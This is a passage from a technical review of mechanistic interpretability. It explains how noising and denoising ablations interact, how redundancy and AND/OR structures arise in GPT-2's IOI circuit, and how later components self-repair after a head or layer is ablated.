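The same outputs also split the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs into three parts: the denoising effect of the component, the effect of restoring only the rest, and the interaction. For the maximum, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For the product, restoring either *a* or *b* alone has no effect, so the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Because the entire gap is interaction, it makes no sense to ask what share of the product's output belongs to *a*.

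Such cases are familiar in medicine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lower it in older ones. Describing alcohol's effect in that study requires specifying an age group. In a transformer, the residual stream always carries information around the patched component, so an interaction is always possible.

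### What makes the interaction large or small

Let Ψ(*z*) be the output as a function of *z*, the residual stream just after the component has written to it. Switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt moves the component's contribution to the stream by a vector δ_M and everything else in the stream by a vector δ_B. The four runs therefore put *z* at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. If Ψ is smooth, as it is in most transformers, then

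interaction = δ_Mᵀ *H̄* δ_B,

where *H̄* is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. Second derivatives measure curvature, meaning how the slope in one direction changes as one moves in another. This gives an upper bound:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × the greatest curvature of Ψ inside the parallelogram.

For the product *a* × *b*, the mixed second derivative is 1 and each input moves by 1, so the formula gives an interaction of exactly 1. For the average, the second derivatives are zero, so the interaction is zero. The formula does not apply to the maximum, which has a kink, but the definition from four runs still does.

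The interaction is zero if the component has the same value on both prompts, if the rest of the network does, or if the later computation adds the effects of the two changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched values of six heads in the IOI circuit from clean to corrupted, and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The error Khemais derived for an ablated head and its layer's MLP is the counterpart of this interaction for weight edits.

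Some artificial models have almost no interaction. Tracr is a tool that translates a human-written program into transformer weights. Researchers test interpretability methods on the resulting models because they already know the right answer. These models store each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of most changes add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained network.

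In trained networks, they ranked every attention head by its noising effect and again by its denoising effect, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family.

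The number of changed words only roughly tracks the distance that matters. In the "greater-than" task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The corrupted prompt changes only 32 to 01, yet the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. Low correlations can exaggerate the disagreement, because a ranking of all heads includes many with almost no effect, whose order may mean little. The results for individual heads are better evidence that the disagreement is real.

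### Which heads each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the IOI heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The effects below are changes in the logit difference, and heads are ranked from most helpful (1) to most harmful (144).

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
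| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

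Researchers usually rank heads by noising, which corrupts a head's output in a clean run, but this undervalues heads that write the answer. Denoising, which restores a head's clean output to a corrupted run, ranks head 9.9 first, yet noising the same head does little harm. Noising head 9.6 even raises the logit difference slightly, which makes the head look harmful. This is partly due to self-repair, in which later heads recompute after the patch. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

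Ranking heads by the denoising effect instead removes the interaction, but it misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 (the size of the circuit) by noising effect, but only head 5.5 does by denoising effect. Head 8.6 drops from first to 133rd. These heads supply information that other heads must use, and the other heads cannot use it on a corrupted prompt.

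The denoising effect depends on the state of the rest of the network just as much as the noising effect does, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it "pure" because it excludes the interaction. It is the component's effect when the rest of the network runs on a prompt in which no name repeats. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, it varies so much between prompts that its standard deviation exceeds the size of its mean. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a separate finding, which seems sensible because its sign distinguishes the name movers from the heads that feed them.

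### Sets of components

The interaction so far is between one component and everything else. To predict what happens when a researcher patches several components at once, one also needs the interactions among them. Write *L*(*S*) for the output lost when a set *S* of components takes its corrupted values in a clean run. For two components, the cross-interaction is

*X*(*A*, *B*) = *L*(*A*, *B*) − *L*(*A*) − *L*(*B*).

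For three, one subtracts the losses of the pairs and adds back those of the single components:

*X*(*A*, *B*, *C*) = *L*(*A*, *B*, *C*) − *L*(*A*, *B*) − *L*(*A*, *C*) − *L*(*B*, *C*) + *L*(*A*) + *L*(*B*) + *L*(*C*).

In general, *X*(*T*) is the sum over all subsets *R* of *T* of (−1)^(|*T*|−|*R*|) *L*(*R*), where |*T*| is the number of components in *T*. Mathematicians call this inclusion–exclusion rule the Möbius transform. The joint loss is the sum of the single losses plus the cross-interactions of every subset with two or more members. *Learning to Understand* (2024) applies the transform to the words of a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress", which a language model trained to judge sentiment scores. Masking "never" also removes every interaction that involves it, and the score falls to −0.96.

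Testing pairs can miss interactions among larger groups of components. Suppose three components are copies of one another and the output is their maximum. Removing any one or two leaves the output unchanged, so every pairwise cross-interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers the output, and the entire drop is a three-way interaction. A complete account of *n* components needs 2ⁿ runs, which is 4,096 for 12 components but about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. This is why some later methods search only for the largest interactions.

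The effects of large sets of components can be far from additive. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 circuit heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone, and the same was true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. An experiment that kept the circuit intact would therefore show the other heads to be mildly useful, but would miss that they push the model toward the wrong name once the circuit is corrupted. Corrupting them as well then raises the logit difference by 1.08.

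The effects of neurons in small groups can come much closer to adding up. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in three small language models. The questions needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz patched in activations from the question that asks only for the first step, which usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction. The joint effects were still about a fifth smaller than the unscaled sums, so there must have been many interactions too small to detect, or some among three or more neurons.

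### AND and OR structures

Heimersheim and Nanda attribute differences between noising and denoising results to AND and OR structures. In an AND structure, noising either input breaks the behavior, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. In an OR structure, denoising either input restores the behavior, but noising only one doesn't break it because the other is still intact. A single noising sweep therefore reveals all the parts of an AND structure, and a single denoising sweep reveals all the parts of an OR structure.

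Chen and colleagues use this contrast to identify the kind of gate a connection belongs to. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the circuit found by noising, OR if it appears only in the one found by denoising, and ADDER if it appears in both. The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits, since an ADDER connection can be mislabeled AND if the noising circuit is much larger, so they keep the number of connections equal. They then removed one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

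OR structures also help explain why automatic searches give unstable results. A search that removes connections one by one will discard one of two interchangeable connections and then have to keep the other. Which one it keeps depends on the order of the search. Gradient estimates taken in the clean state can miss both, because the output barely responds to a small change in either.

The signs of the interaction in the first table and the cross-interaction are easy to confuse because the two measures subtract in opposite orders. The interaction is the effect when the rest of the network is clean minus the effect when it is corrupted. The cross-interaction is the effect of A after B is removed minus its effect while B is present. Redundancy therefore gives a negative interaction but a positive cross-interaction, and serial dependence gives the reverse.

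The IOI circuit contains clear AND structures. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a head that detects repetition have a negative cross-interaction, from −0.004 to −0.503, so ablating one head has less effect once the other has been ablated. In the greater-than task, the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 overlap in a way that is closer to an OR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the output measure by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, a cross-interaction of +0.216. The name movers and their backups show the same pattern more strongly. Gong and colleagues found that ablating them together caused a loss almost twice the sum of their separate losses.

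The gates do not cover every case. The negative name movers and the S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions, as redundant components do, but they are not redundant. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, negative name mover 10.7 does half as much harm (−0.62 instead of −1.25). Its effect depends on head 8.6, and the interaction is positive only because that effect is negative.

A head's interaction with the whole network also doesn't show which heads it interacts with. Three of the backup heads with negative interactions (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) have almost the same effect whether or not the three name movers are corrupted. Head 10.2 has an interaction close to zero, but its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are corrupted. Wang and colleagues had classed all four heads as backups, but they used a different measure, each head's direct effect after mean ablation of the name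 movers.

Published uses of the word "redundancy" also need careful reading. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. The damage from ablating two of its heads separately added up to 2.244, but ablating them together did only 0.732, and the paper describes this pair as redundant. If either head could do the job alone, however, removing one would do little damage and removing both would do more. At least one of these heads does more damage when removed alone than when both are removed, so the pair looks more like an AND structure, or like two outputs that have to stay in balance.

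### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in analyzing ordinary causes. The simplest test of causation is the *but-for* test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Ablating a component is a test of this kind. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), the causes this test identifies are hard to dispute, but it misses others.

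In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) applies a standard example about causation to interpretability. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit at once and break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw passes the but-for test. This is overdetermination, in which several causes act and each would have been enough alone. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, the case is instead preemption, because Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise. Mueller treats backup heads as examples of preemption.

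Mueller expects a single ablation to find the preempting cause and miss only the one in reserve. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that changing either candidate alone does not change the outcome, so the but-for test should miss both. Which prediction holds depends on how complete the backup is. If Billy's rock would have broken the bottle just as thoroughly, removing Suzy's throw makes no difference to the outcome. Ablating a main attention head still has a reduced effect when the backup head restores only part of the lost output.

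The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's remedy for preemption is to hold part of the actual situation fixed while changing the suspected cause. In the framework paper's example, Alice has bad credit, but a lender rejects her because she is a woman and so never checks it. Changing only her gender would not get her the loan, because the lender would then check her credit and she would fail. But if the fact that she did not fail a check is also held fixed, changing her gender changes the outcome. Measuring a direct effect in a transformer works the same way, because it holds the backup heads at the outputs they gave while the name movers were working. Holding components fixed does not help with overdetermination, because the other cause was active all along, and the only way to expose the overdetermination is to remove both causes.

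Whether one action counts as a cause can depend on which alternatives to another action were possible. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given none, only Julie is a cause under Halpern's definition. If her only alternative was half a dose, Jane is a cause too, although what each of them did is the same in both cases. Dyrkolbotn finds this hard to justify. Similarly, in a network, the replacement value for one component may determine whether another appears to matter.

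Mueller argues that redundancy is common in neural networks and that tests of single components therefore miss causes systematically. An ordinary saturating response is enough to produce this problem. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.05 with neither of two inputs, 0.95 with one and almost 1 with both. When both are present, removing one lowers the activation by about 0.05, and removing both lowers it by about 0.95. Mueller rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable, because networks may encode some kinds of behavior more redundantly than others. The missing components would then not be a random sample, and the resulting picture of the model would be biased. *Representation in large language models* (2025) draws the same lesson for philosophy: a part may have a role in producing a behavior even if the behavior survives an intervention on that part.

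Another objection is that real effects vary by degree, so even a partly redundant component should have some effect. Mueller largely accepts this. In 2024, nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and Mueller thought the effects of parallel causes would often add. But researchers usually impose a threshold, such as a minimum effect for inclusion in a circuit or a change in the model's answer. Such a threshold can create overdetermination even when the underlying effects add.

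The effects of Yavuz's neurons, for example, were close to additive, yet in 17 of the 28 cases where the full group of 12 changed the answer, it contained two separate subsets that could each do so alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, which left a smaller margin to overcome, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for this comparison after seeing some of the results. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a related pattern in models answering questions about images that conflict with the models' background knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the researchers ablated a group of 21 heads did not change when they ablated any one of those heads alone. Single ablations still lowered the relevant logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so researchers ablating one head at a time could have found these heads by measuring logits but would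 have missed them by counting changed answers.

A continuous measure only partly solves the problem. When the rest of the network is clean, head 9.9 has about a ninth of its denoising effect and head 9.6 has none. Mueller advises intervening in both directions, by removing a component when it is active and inserting its active value when it is not.

### Closely matched prompts and what they hide

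Researchers can also try to keep the interaction small by choosing prompts that differ as little as possible. The curvature bound supports this, since a small change to the prompt usually changes both the component and the rest of the network only slightly. It also explains why Vig and colleagues found nearly equal noising and denoising effects in their early work on gender bias, where they changed a single pronoun and assumed no interaction. For a question about one narrow difference, such as singular against plural, the two effects may be so close that it hardly matters which one researchers measure.

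But the interaction also vanishes when a component does the same thing on both prompts, in which case patching it has no effect. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, one name still occurs twice, so much of the computation that detects the repetition stays the same. Noising would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. The two rankings agree partly because both leave out the same heads.

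Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ narrowly to explore what a component tracks. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to use. Interactions between components tend to be largest when prompts differ this widely.

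## How much do other components compensate when one is removed?

The name movers write the answer in the IOI task, yet corrupting one of them in a clean run reduces performance surprisingly little. Researchers measure how much the rest of the network compensates by comparing the component's original contribution with how much the output loses when they corrupt it.

### Direct effect minus observed loss

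Rushing and Nanda define the self-repair that follows an ablation as

self-repair = change in the logit of the correct token − change in the ablated component's direct effect.

The changes in the correct token's logit and in the component's direct effect are usually both negative. After the ablation, the component contributes almost nothing to that logit, so self-repair is roughly its original direct effect minus the drop in the logit. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A value above 0.5 would mean the logit rose, which is overcorrection.

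The measure gives only a net figure. Suppose a later neuron needs information from the same head to add 0.3 to the logit, and a backup head adds 0.3 when the first head is removed. The logit falls by 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the measured self-repair is zero, although the backup replaced 0.3 of the loss. Without the backup, the logit would fall by 0.8 and self-repair would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this negative case downstream breakage and leave it out of their study.

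The self-repair measure is of little use for heads that act mainly through other heads. The S-inhibition heads write little toward the answer themselves, but Gong and colleagues found that removing them lowers the IOI logit difference by 1.31. Their measured self-repair is therefore strongly negative, which hides any compensation by other components. A positive value is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that another component took over the removed one's function or that a later component that had been suppressing the answer now suppresses it less.

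### Removing the name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues found the first case of compensation in 2022, when they removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small and the model still did the task. Gong and colleagues report more detailed figures from an experiment that set the heads' outputs to zero. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
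|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, or 11%. If the backup heads have already been removed, the drop is 1.00. Removing all eleven heads causes a loss 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses, while the losses for random sets of the same size were roughly additive. About half of the logit difference remains even after the largest removal, so the model does not rely only on these eleven heads to favor the right name.

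The name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28. Self-repair therefore made up 2.24, or 89% of their contribution. The backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, which accounts for about half of the repair. The direct contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to +0.39 and accounts for the other half. These shares are approximate because Gong and colleagues used each run's own normalization factor.

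A rise in direct effect doesn't prove that the backups were preventing a loss, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is less than the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, probably because later components also responded to the freezing.

The backups also don't switch on at a clear point. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average damage from then ablating one backup rose steadily, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

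### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model doing a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention layer at a time at the last position of the prompt, using replacement values from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked first. Results varied greatly between individual replacements, so they averaged over all 15.

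On most prompts and in most layers, the direct effect of removing a layer was larger than the total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also deprive later layers of information.

To trace the missing loss, McGrath and colleagues computed the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation and added up the changes. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

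The amount of compensation depended on the depth of the ablated layer. Ablating an early layer did great damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect, so we can learn little about them from the comparison. Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with changes in later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

The paper also reports that, at layer 23 of 32, a straight-line relation between direct effect and compensation explains 92% of the variation between prompts. Prompts on which the layer had contributed more therefore showed proportionally more compensation. The 92% measures how regular this pattern was, not how much of the lost effect was restored. The slope of the line was below one at every layer past the 13th, so compensation there was incomplete.

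### Single heads on ordinary text

Deleting a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and both of these findings came from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They used text from The Pile, the broad collection on which the Pythia models trained, and replaced each head's output with values from unrelated passages. A typical head contributes much to the right token only occasionally, so they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. These averages therefore don't describe a head's typical behavior.

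Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair across model sizes and families. The repair was usually partial, leaving a small but noticeable loss at the output. The amount of repair varied so much between heads that no fixed rule, such as "later layers restore 70%", fits.

Self-repair varied even more between individual tokens. In Pythia-410M, the model appears to compensate for the loss of heads 22.11 and 20.6 on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, so ablating a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. Head 20.14 of the same model sometimes has a large direct effect, but the size of that effect hardly predicts how the logit changes when the head is ablated. McGrath and colleagues had seen similarly weak relations in some layers. Rushing and Nanda had expected a smaller intervention to give cleaner results,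 but it did not. They gave no overall percentage for self-repair because dividing by a head's direct effect often produces extreme values.

The value that replaces a component's output can cause some of the overcorrection. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalization step can still respond. Replacing the head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping. They advise against zero ablation for this reason. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation for their IOI figures, which may contain some of the same distortion. But normalization did not cause all of the repair in their experiment, because freezing the backups removed part of it.

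Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is tolerable for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they will usually stay near the top of a ranking even if an ablation understates their effects. The ranking could miss components near the cutoff, and components in narrow tasks where the rest of the network makes up for almost all of the lost effect, or more than all of it. Name mover 9.6, which looks harmful in a clean IOI run, is an example of the latter. Rushing and Nanda also have the informal impression that other parts of the network do not compensate for the loss of previous token and induction heads. Gong and colleagues' figures fit this, since removing the induction heads from the IOI circuit had an effect of 1.34, almost five times that of removing the name movers.

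### Measurements in larger and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how repair changes with model size. They used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task, starting with the one with the largest direct effect. Because the same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, they compared the models at the point where the removed direct effects added up to 0.5 logits, interpolating between measurements where necessary.

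| Model | Direct effect removed | Restored | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The smallest model overcorrected slightly on average, while the largest restored about a quarter of the loss. Part of the difference comes from some later heads in the small model, which normally lower the answer's logit and lower it less once the retrieval heads are removed. Other heads also responded less in the larger models. In a separate comparison, with about 0.8 logits removed, the attention heads outside these two groups made up for about 80% of the remaining deficit at 410 million parameters and about 9% at 12 billion. Gupta and colleagues found that repair also shrank with size in a second model family, OPT.

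Large models can still have substantial self-repair. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% in its middle layers. That experiment removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, and the trend with size may be specific to retrieving names.

The same paper shows that other components can also compensate when a component is damaged but not removed. Rounding weights to 4-bit precision is a common way to reduce the memory a model needs. Gupta and colleagues deliberately did this badly to ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

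Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, the verdict depended largely on one or two neurons. Giving these neurons the values they take on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

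Ahmad and colleagues then gradually weakened and reversed the neurons' signal, and measured how much 81 later units contributed at each setting. As the signal weakened, 52 units shifted toward supporting the right verdict, 16 shifted away from it, and 13 showed no reliable change. One neuron in Gemma went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9, although some of the settings pushed the original neurons far outside their normal range. The proportions are weak evidence about these networks as a whole, because the researchers had chosen units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Compensation was also far from complete, since the drop of 53% to 57% remained after every later unit had responded.

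Evidence that newer models contain dedicated backups is less direct. Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads from each of eight models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, and then removed ten more heads that had grown in importance. The combined loss was 1.9 to 22 times as large as when the ten extra heads were chosen at random. In three models, however, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads instead did more damage. The extra heads may therefore include some that already mattered before the first four were removed.

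How much a behavior depends on any one head also differs between models. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, some answers changed when a group of heads was ablated but not when any single head was. These made up 35.3% of the answers changed by the group ablation in PaliGemma 3B, compared with 85.5% in Qwen-VL 7B. In PaliGemma, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. These figures measure redundancy, but they don't show whether the remaining heads changed what they were doing after the ablation.

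*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) looked for compensation in a vision model that is only partly a transformer. It compared removing a block with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

Training can change how much a model self-repairs. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's measure to name mover 9.9 while fine-tuning a model on the IOI task. Self-repair for that head grew roughly in proportion to training time and then shifted abruptly. The result covers only one head, but it suggests that self-repair measured at one checkpoint may be different at a later one.

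### Which IOI heads are backups?

Wang and colleagues list heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 among their eight backups, but these three matter about as much when the name movers are working as when they aren't. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted each of the eight heads in both states, and the table shows the resulting loss in logit difference.

| Head | Behavior according to Wang and colleagues | Loss, name movers intact | Loss, name movers corrupted |
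|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes negatively | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and favors that name | −0.359 | 0.237 |

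The average loss over the eight heads roughly triples, from 0.06 to 0.19. More than half of the increase comes from head 11.2, which hurts performance on the task in the intact model but improves it after the removal.

The selection rule explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and then selected the heads outside the other groups whose effect on the logit difference, measured after the removal, exceeded 2%, a cutoff they called arbitrary. The rule does not require a head's effect to grow after the removal, so a head with a steady, modest effect can qualify.

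The layout of the network also limits which heads can respond. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the third name mover is one layer later. All the heads in a layer read the same input, so removing the name movers cannot change what heads 9.0 and 9.7 write. The importance of these two heads can change only through how later parts of the network use their output.

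Heads 10.10 and 10.1 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects, and the difference matters here. A backup's direct effect rises if it writes more toward the right name after the name movers are removed. But its total effect may stay the same if self-repair by later heads would also make up for the loss of that backup. This explanation would reconcile the two results, though neither paper tests it head by head.

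The two studies also used different replacement values. Wang and colleagues used averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from single prompts, which can insert information about particular wrong names. This difference is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed. Whether they used zeros, averages, resampled values or random noise, a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% to 97% of the time. However, their ranking counts any change in the model's output, so it doesn't refute Vaidyanathan and colleagues. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect, measured by its squared size, lay along the difference between the two names.

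The list of eight backup heads may also be incomplete. Gong and colleagues searched the intact model for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. They found five, three of which were already documented as backups. Removing the name movers made the two new ones, heads 11.1 and 11.6, more important. Whether a head counts as a backup also depends on the task, since Rushing and Nanda observed that on more general text the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation.

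The evidence that the eight backups compensate as a group is stronger than the evidence for each one individually. Removing all eight causes a loss of 0.30 when the name movers are intact and 1.02 when the name movers have been removed. Testing one backup at a time can miss much of this increase because the other seven remain in place.

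## Why does compensation happen?

An ablation does not change the network's weights, so any compensation must come from later parts of the network applying their usual functions to a changed residual stream. Researchers have identified several such responses but disagree about whether some later components are dormant backups that start working only after another component is removed.

### The final rescaling

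The simplest response involves no attention head or neuron. If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, the final normalization step divides it by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. Rushing and Nanda derived the effect for a head in the last layer of a model where only this step can still respond. With *S* as the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ as the divisor after it,

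change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, rather than the −0.5 expected with a fixed divisor. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss because it enlarges the whole remaining logit, which is much larger than the head's contribution.

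The divisor tends to shrink because components that favor the same token write in similar directions, so a helpful head's output points roughly the same way as the stream. An unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the lost length. Rushing and Nanda measured how often the divisor fell when they ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. It fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

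As a rough guide, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. On many tokens, rescaling restored more than the head had contributed, so they capped each token's share at 100%. The capped average could also mean that rescaling restores everything on about 30% of tokens and little on the others. Elsewhere, the paper gives 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

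### Components that oppose the answer

Some repair comes from components that normally lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes how head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers logits. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love", which is already in the text. Because of that prediction, head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

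Copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does on ordinary web text. When McDougall and colleagues removed the rest of its behavior, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Copy suppression also makes it a negative name mover in the IOI task. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers that name's logit. When the name movers are removed, "Mary" is predicted less strongly, so head 10.7 lowers its logit less.

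To measure how much repair this causes, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared each later head's direct contribution before and after. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, accounted for 39% of the total rise. The repair is a side effect of preventing naive repetition, which lowers the model's loss on ordinary text. The two heads also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is removed, the prediction it would have lowered stays in the residual stream, and head 11.10 lowers it instead.

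When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup name movers attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backups attend to the name more and copy it. The negative heads and the backups also seem to read different signals. The negative heads respond partly to the direction in the stream that represents the predicted name. Removing that direction from the signal the backups read made little difference for most of them, so those backups must depend on something else that the name movers write.

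Gupta and colleagues found a similar split in Pythia-410M. They removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads, without ablating the retrieval heads themselves. The copy-suppression heads then suppressed the answer less, but the backup heads, which had responded to a full ablation, hardly changed. The backups' response presumably depends on a route through other components. When the researchers ablated ten retrieval heads one after another, the backups' contribution grew and the suppression faded, with almost none left after the tenth.

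Individual neurons can oppose an answer too. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that reads it and adds −0.7*x*, for a net effect of 0.3*x*. They call the second component's action erasure. Removing the first component also stops the erasure, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x* and the measured self-repair is 0.7*x*, which they call anti-erasure. If the erasure were complete, removing the first component would leave the logit unchanged, just as if it had a perfect backup, but this would be because its contribution never reached the output.

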